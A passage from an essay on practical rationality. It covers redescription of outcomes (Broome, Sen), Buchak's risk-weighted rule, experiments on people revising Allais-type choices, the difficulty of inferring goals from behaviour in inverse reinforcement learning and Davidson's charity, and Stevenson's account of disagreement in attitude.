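With these numbers, the new description works only if she values the disappointment below −1, so she must think it further below ordinary nothing than a million is above it. Someone who minds disappointment that much should also be reluctant to risk other large, certain prizes, so the description doesn't fit her if she risks them happily.

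### Maurice and the polite guest

Broome used a traveller called Maurice to argue that this way of defending people goes too far. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome because mountains frighten him. Between Rome and staying at home, he prefers home because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

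These preferences seem to run in a circle and so to violate transitivity. They could also cost him money. If Maurice has a ticket to Rome and will pay a little to switch to any option he prefers, he will pay to stay at home, pay again to go mountaineering, and pay a third time to get back his ticket to Rome. Instrumentalists can object to this without judging the merits of going to Rome.

Maurice can answer that "home" refers to two outcomes, because staying home is restful if he has turned down Rome but cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. He ranks the restful stay first, then Rome, then the mountains, then the cowardly stay. This ranking is not circular and accounts for all three of his choices.

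Broome worries that anyone can do the same. Any two outcomes differ in some way, if only in what the person turned down to get them. If every difference counts, a critic can never show that anyone's preferences are circular, and transitivity places no limit on them. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome concluded that redescription must have limits, and proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It is plausibly rational to prefer an outcome because it avoids cowardice, but not because it avoids a Tuesday, at least if Parfit was right that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

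But a limit of this kind is a judgment about what may rationally matter to people. Broome was arguing against what he called moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If he is right, moderate Humeans must either accept an axiom that no one's preferences can violate or judge which preferences are reasonable, which they had hoped to avoid.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point with the example of a dinner guest who politely avoids taking the last apple. She takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. To an observer who records only "apple" and "nothing", her choices look inconsistent, because she seems to prefer nothing to an apple until another apple appears. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, because their consistency depends on what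 the person is trying to do.

The guest troubles instrumentalists less than Maurice might. They can accept that an observer has to know her goals and deny only that he has to approve of them. He can understand that she wants to be polite, and find her choices consistent, even if he thinks table manners are silly.

### Dreier's defence

Dreier has tried to answer Broome. He asks what "utility" and "preference" must mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality and not just a way to predict markets. His answer, roughly, is that the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes differ. If Maurice minds being a coward, his two stays at home are different outcomes for him. If he doesn't mind, they are the same outcome, and his preferences really are circular. Whether he minds is a fact about Maurice, which a critic can try to discover without asking whether he ought to mind.

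In a related reply, *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* concludes that Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism, because standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the agent.

These replies make the axioms useful again only if we can find out what Maurice minds. We cannot tell from his three choices, because they fit either description. Broome pointed out that Maurice cannot choose between a restful stay at home and a cowardly one, since they belong to different situations. A friend might avoid this problem by asking which invitation Maurice would rather receive if he were going to decline it either way. If he would pay to be asked to Rome instead of the mountains, he probably does mind. A critic could say that the friend has only created two new outcomes, but people's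 feelings, explanations and other choices are evidence too, and we often use them to decide whether someone has changed his mind or had a reason we had missed.

Dreier's defence answers the charge that the axioms forbid nothing, since they forbid Maurice's choices if he doesn't care about cowardice. But it also limits which preferences an instrumentalist can criticise. Suppose another traveller has the same circular preferences and sincerely says that he cares which option he turned down for its own sake, not to avoid cowardice or boredom. Broome can say that it isn't rational to care about this difference. Dreier's instrumentalist has to treat caring about it as one more unusual goal, like a man's wish to have radios switched on.

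### Buchak's rule

Redescription rescues the choice of A and D by changing the outcomes. Buchak rescues it by changing the rule, as the observer did when he squared the singer's chances of survival. Buchak holds that a person's attitude to risk is a separate matter from what she wants and what she believes. For a gamble with two outcomes, in which p is the chance of the better one, the risk-weighted value is

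u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The function r represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious. A fair coin flip between utilities of 0 and 100 is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, instead of its expected utility of 50. She would therefore choose a sure 40 over the flip, while someone who maximises expected utility would choose the flip, even if they both have the same goals and agree that the coin is fair.

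The cautious rule also allows her to prefer A to B and D to C when outcomes are described only as amounts of money, without distinguishing two kinds of nothing. If she values nothing at 0, a million at 1 and 5 million at 2, A is worth 1. B offers a 0.99 chance of at least a million and a 0.10 chance of a further improvement to 5 million. The rule squares these chances, so B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, which is less than A. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, which is less than D at 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

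Defenders of expected utility object that the cautious rule is irrational because it can make a person defeat her own plans. Suppose she has chosen A, and someone then tells her only that her ticket is numbered between 1 and 11. She now switches to B, because A still gives her a certain million, worth 1, while B gives her ten chances in eleven of winning 5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. These are the only tickets on which A and B differ. If she foresees the switch, she should be willing to pay a little in advance to make it impossible, or not to hear the news. An expected utility maximiser never has to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

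A supporter of Buchak can reply that the agent cared about the whole gamble, including the near-certainty of getting at least a million, and can sensibly stick to the plan that suited it. The objector will say that sticking to the plan means taking what she now considers the worse option.

Another objection is that over thousands of coin flips the average will almost certainly be close to 50, so anyone who sells each flip for 30 will lose a great deal. But someone following the cautious rule doesn't have to sell at that price if she considers the flips together. The combined winnings from two flips are worth 0.75² × 100 + 0.25² × 100 = 62.5 to her, which is more than twice 25, and the value per flip approaches 50 as the number of flips grows. The long-run argument also has little force for a patient who will choose a treatment for throat cancer only once.

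An instrumentalist can take either side in this dispute without judging anyone's goals. But she can't settle it just by requiring consistency, since a person who follows Buchak's rule is consistent by that rule. She needs an argument for one standard of consistency over another.

### What people do when they see the conflict

Savage himself chose A and D when Allais first presented the problem. After working through the ticket table, he kept A but switched from D to C. In 1954 he wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt some attraction to D.

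Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend the reasoning that led Savage to this correction, but deny that it supports the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. Savage found on reflection that he accepted the principle behind the table, but someone else might look at the same table and reject the principle.

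In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested how common Savage's reaction was. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who had violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's view. When everyone chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. The gambles were imaginary and the group was small, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two much larger repetitions that support the result.

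In one of these, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them violated the axiom. Afterwards 61 did, because 32 people had stopped violating it and 33 had started. Of the final 61, 50 violated it in Allais's direction. Both arguments persuaded people, so this is poor evidence that careful reflection leads everyone to Savage's conclusion.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the axioms by a different method. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted rules to make choices for them. The rules included six standard axioms, which the researchers explained with coloured circles instead of formulas. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and preferred lottery A to B and B to C would automatically receive A instead of C. Anyone who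 refused a rule would make the choice themselves. The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because earlier subjects had violated the axioms in them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and any of their decisions might determine their pay.

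About 85% of people accepted each axiom on average. Only about 10% accepted the opposite rules that the researchers had included as a check, such as choosing the third lottery over the first. Accepting an axiom did not make people any more likely to obey it. What they did about the conflicts depended a great deal on the axiom:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
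|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the axiom. Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, if you choose an option from three, you should also choose it when one of the others is removed. Sen's guest breaks this rule when she leaves the last apple. People accepted the rule for lotteries, where manners don't matter, so their answers don't show that they would apply it at dinner.

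Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that when people violated an axiom they had accepted, about half the violations were mistakes by their own standards. Instrumentalists want to make this kind of criticism because it relies on a principle the person has endorsed. But the evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom at stake in Allais's problem. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to fit that rule just as often. Many of these people may have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

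People who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop the independence axiom as to change their choices. Below-average scorers changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom. If conforming to the axiom were simply a matter of thinking harder, we would expect the above-average scorers to favor changing their choices more strongly than the below-average scorers did.

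Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time and found that people were more willing to correct their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They also ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference is real but smaller than in the laboratory.

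Bayle and colleagues interpret persistent violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom, but they also suggest that people may not understand how the more complicated axioms apply to their choices. A critic can't accuse people who understand independence and reject it of failing by their own standards, though she may still be able to teach those who don't understand it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the earlier design had favoured the axioms. The standard rules may have looked especially sensible beside their absurd opposites, and the on-screen display of the lotteries gave no hint of why someone might break the standard rules. The researchers removed the opposite rules and let people in Bonn reconsider all their choices, even those that had not conflicted with a rule. They also made clear what each lottery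 would have paid if the other had won.

Suppose one lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30 and a 42% chance of paying €9, and a second is the same except that its chance of paying €9 is 38%. Anyone who looks only at amounts and chances should take the first. But the same randomly drawn number decides both lotteries, and there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. A person who dreads that regret may prefer the second, just as the person who chose A and D dreaded losing a certain million.

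The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Among the 237 people in the main analysis, about 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. Only 40% of participants initially accepted branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that choosing A and D violates, compared with 82% in the Ohio experiment.

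Herweg and colleagues may have overcorrected, because they count someone as an intentional violator if she never accepted an axiom, broke it and then left all her answers unchanged. She counts even if she was tired or hadn't followed the explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck excluded such people from the final stage of their experiment, which removed some of those most likely to oppose the axioms. The two teams therefore disagree partly about whom to count. Their results agree better on the narrower point that people regard some of their own violations as mistakes.

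### What would settle the question

Savage and Allais disagreed about what counted as evidence. According to *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage thought of the theory as a generalised characterisation. Many people choosing A and D was therefore a serious problem for Allais's opponents only if they accepted his view of the axioms.

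A better experiment could at least establish whether a person is inconsistent by her own standards. Before she chose anything, researchers would ask her which differences between outcomes mattered to her, including whether she would mind losing a guaranteed prize. They would check that she could apply independence to a new example and show her the arguments on both sides. Then they would give her Allais's choices along with others that the same concern ought to affect. If she had said that she would hate to lose a guaranteed million, and she gave up money elsewhere to avoid similar losses, her choice of A and D would be consistent. If she had said that only the money mattered, and mentioned regret only after seeing the ticket table, the researchers would have some reason to suspect that the regret was an excuse. They couldn't be sure, since people sometimes learn what they care about by making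 a choice.

No result of this kind could refute Broome, because he was asking which differences may rationally matter, and an experiment can show only which differences do matter to people. It also could not settle whether someone who understood both Buchak's rule and expected utility, and was content with either, should follow one or the other. An instrumentalist can test people's consistency without judging their goals if she is satisfied with criticising them by the distinctions and the rule they accept. But to call a traveller with circular preferences irrational even when he sincerely cares about every difference he mentions, she has to say that some of those differences are not worth caring about.

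## Whether an outsider can tell an unusual goal from a mistake

A critic who wants to judge people by their own goals usually has to infer those goals from what they do. But the same behaviour can come from a competent person with an unusual goal or an incompetent person with a common one. For example, a father who loses at chess to his young daughter may have tried to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose.

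*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice can call, paying to compare hands with Bob, or fold and give up. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. If he were equally likely to hold any two of the 45 cards she can't see, the chance would be 1 in 990. Alice calls, although Bob has been playing very confidently.

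She may want money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Suppose that calling wins her 100 if her hand is better and loses her 100 if it is worse, and count folding as 0. If p is the probability she gives to having the better hand, then:

- If she wants money, calling is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.
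- If she wants Bob to win, calling is worth 100 − 200p.

So she should call for money if p is above 1/2, and to please Bob if p is below 1/2.

| What Alice believes | She wants money | She wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Her hand is probably better | Calling is correct | Calling is a mistake |
| Her hand is probably worse | Calling is a mistake | Calling is correct |

A spectator who sees only the call can't tell which of the four descriptions is true.

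### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered a similar problem about language. What a speaker means by a sentence depends on what she believes, and an interpreter starting from scratch knows neither. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's thoughts fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world.

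In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat look alike, so he may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" in an unusual way. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity would prefer this explanation to one that attributes a false belief to him.

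In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson extended the principle to what people value. An interpreter should try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. He reasoned that we can recognise someone's error only if we agree with them about much else. Nobody could say that Alice had misjudged Bob's cards without first crediting her with many true beliefs about cards and poker.

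The principle of charity helps less when an observer has to choose between a strange goal and a mistake. If Alice calls although she has seen Bob's tens, the observer can assume either that she is competent and has an unusual goal, or that she has an ordinary goal and made a mistake. Each reading is charitable in one respect and uncharitable in another, and Davidson accepted that the evidence may fit more than one interpretation. An observer looking for a "lover of the good" is also biased against unusual goals from the start. If they see nothing good in counting grass, they will keep searching for a hidden purpose.

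Other philosophers prefer a principle of humanity, which a Lander University teaching page describes as trying to maximise intelligibility instead of truth. It lets an interpreter attribute false beliefs that anyone in the same position might have held, such as the Greek sailors' belief in Poseidon. This makes it better for interpreting mistakes, since many are easy to understand, but it is less useful for goals the observer has never felt drawn to.

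### Revealed preference

Economists, by contrast, have often assumed that people choose competently. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed deriving a consumer's preferences from her purchases. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. She is inconsistent if she then buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose a shopper has £10 a week for tea and coffee. In the first week, tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and she buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four of tea and two of coffee. Each week she spends the full £10, although she could buy the other week's basket for £8. No fixed preference between the two baskets explains both purchases.

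An economist who finds this conflict still doesn't know its cause. The shopper may have misread the prices, or a friend who drinks a lot of tea may have come to stay. If her purchases don't conflict, the economist assumes she wanted whatever she chose, so a woman who mistakes petrol for gin and picks it over water reveals a preference for petrol. Economists can avoid this conclusion by attributing a false belief to her, but they then need evidence of her beliefs besides the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann think revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

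### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the difficulty is general. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program infers what people want from what they do. Their proof uses three terms:

- A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, and stands for what she wants.
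- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her skill, biases and errors.

An account of a person's behaviour consists of a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into her policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right pair. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

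Even so, he can't rule out any reward function. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. In Alice's case, the following three accounts all fit:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Calls |
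| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Calls |
| Ignores rewards and acts this way anyway | 0 | 0 | Calls |

In the first account she gets exactly what she wants, in the second she always does what she least wants, and in the third she has no goals. An observer can extend each account to everything she does by giving a reward of 1, −1 or 0, respectively, to each action in her policy.

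The same reversal works on a sensible account. If we describe Alice as wanting money and making certain familiar errors, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new account predicts the same behaviour but implies that she wants to lose money.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on Alice's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever that person does, Alice might have goals that the best available actions would have served far better. The shortfall could be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

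### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often follow Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this advice doesn't exclude the second and third accounts of Alice, even though both seem contrived. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

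Running an account's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each account in the table consists of a description of the policy and one short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else", so all three are about as simple as an account can be. Reversing a sensible account also adds very little to its length, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

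A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each of a person's biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone who calls this a bias has to say how much each person would have paid without it, and watching what people pay doesn't reveal that amount.

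Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than contrived ones. This could be false if people's brains contain something like separate goals and methods of planning, because the shortest description of human behaviour might then have to include them. Even in that case, the sensible account would only tie with the contrived ones, because those add so little to a description of the behaviour.

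A critic could also object that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol, but they would have to know that account already.

### What observers have to assume

People judge one another's goals and errors every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. The researchers call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

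For example, we could assume that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, which would rule out the second account of Alice. We could assume that most poker players want money, or that people make more errors on hard problems than on easy ones. Researchers can also assume particular kinds of error. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning, but their method needs a list of biases to look for.

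Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Alice wants is a fact about Alice, and "most poker players want money" is an ordinary generalisation that could be false. The comparison fits better when an observer has to decide whether a lasting habit is a bias or a taste. If a man always spends his wages within a week, calling his impatience a defect in planning involves a view about how people should treat their future. Such views vary, and a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

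### Inferring goals in a maze

To test which assumptions people use, the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In three experiments, people judged a figure's goal while it was still moving, judged in retrospect what its goal had been, or predicted what it would do next.

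The researchers then built a model of how an observer might reach these judgments. In the model, a figure can stay where it is or move in any of eight directions. Staying or moving straight costs 1, moving diagonally costs √2, and the costs stop when the figure reaches its goal. The figure usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes strays from it. The observer works backwards using Bayes' rule:

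P(goal, given the moves) ∝ P(moves, given the goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a figure stands in a corridor with object A three squares to the east and object B three squares to the west. To reach A, it needs 3 moves if it starts by going east and 5 if it starts by going west. Suppose also that the probability of each move is proportional to e^(−β × route length), where β measures how reliably the figure favours shorter routes. With β = 1, the figure first moves east with probability 0.88 if it wants A and 0.12 if it wants B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step east raises the probability that it wants A to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

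The inference depends on the value of β. With β = 0, the figure moves at random and the observer learns nothing. With β = −1, it favours less efficient routes, so the same step east makes B the more likely goal, with probability 0.88. These are the same possibilities as in the table about Alice. An observer who assumes near-rationality can infer goals from movements because that assumption rules out both random movement and a preference for less efficient routes.

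Baker and colleagues report that their models predicted people's judgments with "surprising quantitative accuracy". They also compared several assumptions about what goals a figure might have, including goals that change on the way and goals with intermediate stops. In real life, too, a woman who suddenly turns and runs back down the street may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and set off on her next errand, or she may be acting erratically.

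The experiments are good evidence that people assume near-rationality when they infer goals, but weaker evidence that they infer goals correctly, because the researchers compared the model with people's judgments and the animated figures had no real goals against which to check those judgments. The figures in the model also knew the whole maze, so an observer using it could never conclude that a figure had taken a wrong turn because it didn't know about a wall.

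### Inferring goals and errors together

Similar methods work on real behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys what economists and computer scientists have learned about inferring preferences from sequences of choices. One team correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips set aside for testing. Another inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

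An inferred goal can predict behaviour successfully and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust explain that a researcher can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a researcher leaves something out, the inferred reward can include the effects of people's beliefs or constraints. A van driver who never uses a certain street may dislike it, expect a traffic jam there, or have a van that exceeds the street's weight limit. All three explanations predict the same route until the council lifts the limit or the jam clears.

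Watching people in changed circumstances can therefore help. Researchers have proved that they can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results, if they are right about how the person plans. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described remains however many environments an observer studies, because a reversed planner with reversed rewards behaves the same way as the original in all of them.

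Another approach is to study people whose goal is hardly in doubt. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, and used that assumption to infer what the players believed about serving in different directions. They concluded in 2025 that players sometimes served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. The argument is persuasive because few people would suggest that a professional prefers serving in one direction for its own sake. It would be much harder to make about patients choosing between treatments, because their goals are what the observer wants to discover.

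Beliefs are no easier to infer from behaviour than goals are. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour as compatible with a range of models of the world, and examines what the agent might do given that uncertainty. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work has yet been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because they have irrational beliefs.

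### How people judge other people's choices

Observers often have to decide whether to let someone make a choice that looks like a mistake. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) studied how they decide in *What Motivates Paternalism?* Participants called Choice Architects chose which of three options to make available to a later participant, the Chooser. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and options that paid more that day paid less in total.

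One option gave a Chooser nothing on the day and 15 later. When an alternative was 2 on the day and 9 later, 15% of Architects withheld that alternative. When it was 4 on the day and 2 later, 31% did. A Chooser whose rent is due that day might have a good reason to take the 4 and 2, even though it totals 9 less than waiting and most people would probably call it a mistake. Most Architects left it available.

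The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations for removing options. Architects could send the Chooser any message and could mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't need to remove options to give advice. Removing an option couldn't spare the Chooser temptation either, because Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available. Most Architects believed their restrictions helped.

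Many economists justify such restrictions by arguing that immediate rewards tempt people to act against their own long-term preferences. If the Architects had worried about this, they should have relaxed their restrictions when all the payments were in the future. Instead they required slightly more patience. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, which is closer to judging a goal than to correcting an error.

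Ambuehl and colleagues then compared what Architects chose for themselves with what they allowed others. The more patient Architects imposed more patience on others. The researchers call this ideals-projective paternalism, meaning that people steer others towards their own ideals. If Architects had instead wanted to save others from the weaknesses they saw in themselves, the least patient should have imposed the most patience. The correlation doesn't show whether an Architect believes that others share her values or that her values are correct, and the researchers' term covers both.

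Architects also wrongly expected Choosers to choose much as they would themselves, so a patient Architect who removed an impatient option expected few people to miss it. The researchers conclude that the interventions were systematically misguided, even by the Architects' own aims. They found a similar pattern outside the experiment, in that lighter drinkers were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

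The Architects took account of what Choosers wanted, imposing substantially more patience on those who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on those who said they were content. This was a sensible use of evidence, since someone who is unhappy with her impatience is more likely to regard an impatient choice as a mistake. When the Architects knew less, they relied on their own preferences, much as Davidson's interpreter relies on his own idea of the good.

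### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Repeated choices help an outsider tell a goal from a mistake because random errors vary while a goal persists. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice wants Bob to win. He then sees her call when she knows her hand is worse than Bob's. If a player who wanted Bob to win would do this 90% of the time, and one who wanted money would do it by mistake 5% of the time, the probability that she wants Bob to win rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. If she makes the same choice again, the probability rises to about 94%.

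That second step assumes that her mistakes are independent. If Alice has misunderstood the rules and thinks her hand beats his, she will make the same mistake every time, and the spectator will learn almost nothing from seeing it repeated. Observing her in different situations is then more informative. Similarly, a father who plays chess well against adults but repeatedly leaves his queen undefended against his daughter is probably not a weak player. This conclusion assumes that his skill doesn't depend on his opponent, which is reasonable unless he is tired or drunk.

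We can also see how a person responds to information. If someone explains the rules to Alice and she stops calling with worse hands, she had probably been making a mistake. If she understands the explanation and continues, an unusual goal becomes more likely. Practice, more time and higher stakes can reveal errors in the same way, though some biases persist despite all three.

Regret is harder to interpret. A player who loses a sensible bet may wish she hadn't made it, although she made no mistake. A smoker may regret his habit after a diagnosis because he underestimated the risk, or because he now cares more about living to seventy. It helps to ask what he regrets and whether he would have regretted it given what he knew at the time.

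People can say what they want. Speech is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, and Alice would have good reason to lie if Bob were listening. But most people can describe goals that an observer would never have guessed, and a conversation can test goals and beliefs separately. A doctor whose patient refuses surgery for throat cancer can ask what she thinks her chances are with each treatment. If she thinks they are equal, he can correct her and ask again. If she gives the right figures, says how much her voice matters to her, and makes the same choice a week later, he has little reason to call her choice a mistake, even if he would have chosen surgery himself.

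## Whether two people who give different verdicts contradict each other

A doctor and his patient may agree about her chances with each treatment for throat cancer and about how much her voice matters to her, but she may still call radiation the logical choice while he says surgery is. Whether they contradict each other, so that at least one of them must be wrong, depends on what they mean by "logical".

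### The relative reading

On the relative reading, "logical" is short for "logical given certain goals", and listeners usually have to work out whose goals the speaker means. People use "on the left" in a similar way. A shop can be on the left for someone walking up the street and on the right for someone walking down it, but the two don't disagree about where it is. If the patient means her own goals and the doctor means his, she is saying that radiation serves her goals best, and he is saying that surgery would serve his best if he had her disease. Both statements can be true together, so they don't contradict each other.

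The two people contradict each other if both are judging by the patient's goals. In that case, one of them has made a mistake about the medicine, what the patient wants, or the arithmetic, and they can look for it together.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson raised a difficulty for definitions of this kind in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He took Thomas Hobbes to define "good" as "desired by me". If one person says that something is good and another says it isn't, then on this definition the first means "I desire this" and the second means "I don't". Both statements can be true, so the speakers think they disagree only because they have confused their pronouns. Stevenson thought that any adequate account of "good" must let people disagree sensibly about what is good. Defining "good" as what the speaker's community desires doesn't help, because people from different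 communities then couldn't disagree.

The relative reading of "logical" has the same problem, because it doesn't explain what the doctor and patient are still arguing about. He may accept that radiation best serves her goals and still urge her to have surgery, and she will feel that he is opposing her. If they had merely misunderstood each other, they would have stopped arguing once they had said whose goals they meant.

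### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson answered that people can disagree without having incompatible beliefs. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* retells, two people want to have dinner together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. They may agree about what every restaurant in town is like. Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude, because their wishes can't both come true and at least one of them wants their wishes to match. A disagreement in belief involves beliefs that can't both be true.

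Disagreement about facts and disagreement about goals can occur separately. Two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease may disagree about whether a treatment will work. Or they may agree that one treatment would cure one disease and a second treatment would cure another, but disagree about which to fund. A dispute over wages usually involves both kinds of disagreement, since the union and the company want different things and may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's earnings.

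Two people can have different goals without disagreeing in attitude. The singer and the accountant value their voices differently, but each can have her own treatment, and neither has to care what the other chooses. But if the singer's husband wants her to have surgery and she doesn't, they disagree in attitude, because she can't follow both their wishes.

Stevenson held that people use words like "good" mainly to influence one another's attitudes, not to describe them. A munitions maker who calls war good won't back down if someone proves that most people disapprove of it, and he may insist all the more because he has more people to persuade. If "logical" works the same way, the husband who calls surgery the logical choice is recommending it, and his wife is resisting.

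Stevenson's account fits "logical" less well than the ethical words he was writing about. "That's illogical" usually suggests that someone has made a mistake in her reasoning. If a husband knows that his wife has made no such mistake, and simply wants her to live, he misleads her by calling her choice illogical. Stevenson can explain why he is tempted to use the word, since it may well sway her, but the accusation is still false. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, finds that the variety of people's ethical judgments causes problems both for theories that treat such judgments as beliefs and for theories that don't.

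Facts can still change attitudes. Employees may turn against their chief executive when they learn how much she earns. According to Oxford University Press's summary of Stevenson's essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", he thought that science can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that this can help with disagreements in attitude. But he also thought that people who agree on all the facts may remain in conflict.

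### Ten miners

People can also give different verdicts because they know different things. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a rescuer who knows that ten miners are in shaft A or shaft B but has no idea which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and she has enough sandbags to block only one. If she does, all the water will go into the other. If she blocks neither, both will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown. The number of survivors depends on where the miners are:

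| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average, if A and B are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

She should block neither shaft, although she knows that blocking one of them would save everyone. Then an adviser arrives who knows that the miners are in A. She tells him that she ought to block neither shaft, and he replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." They both want to save as many miners as possible, so their goals don't conflict. Kolodny and MacFarlane compare several accounts of "ought", which differ over whose information determines whether such statements are true.

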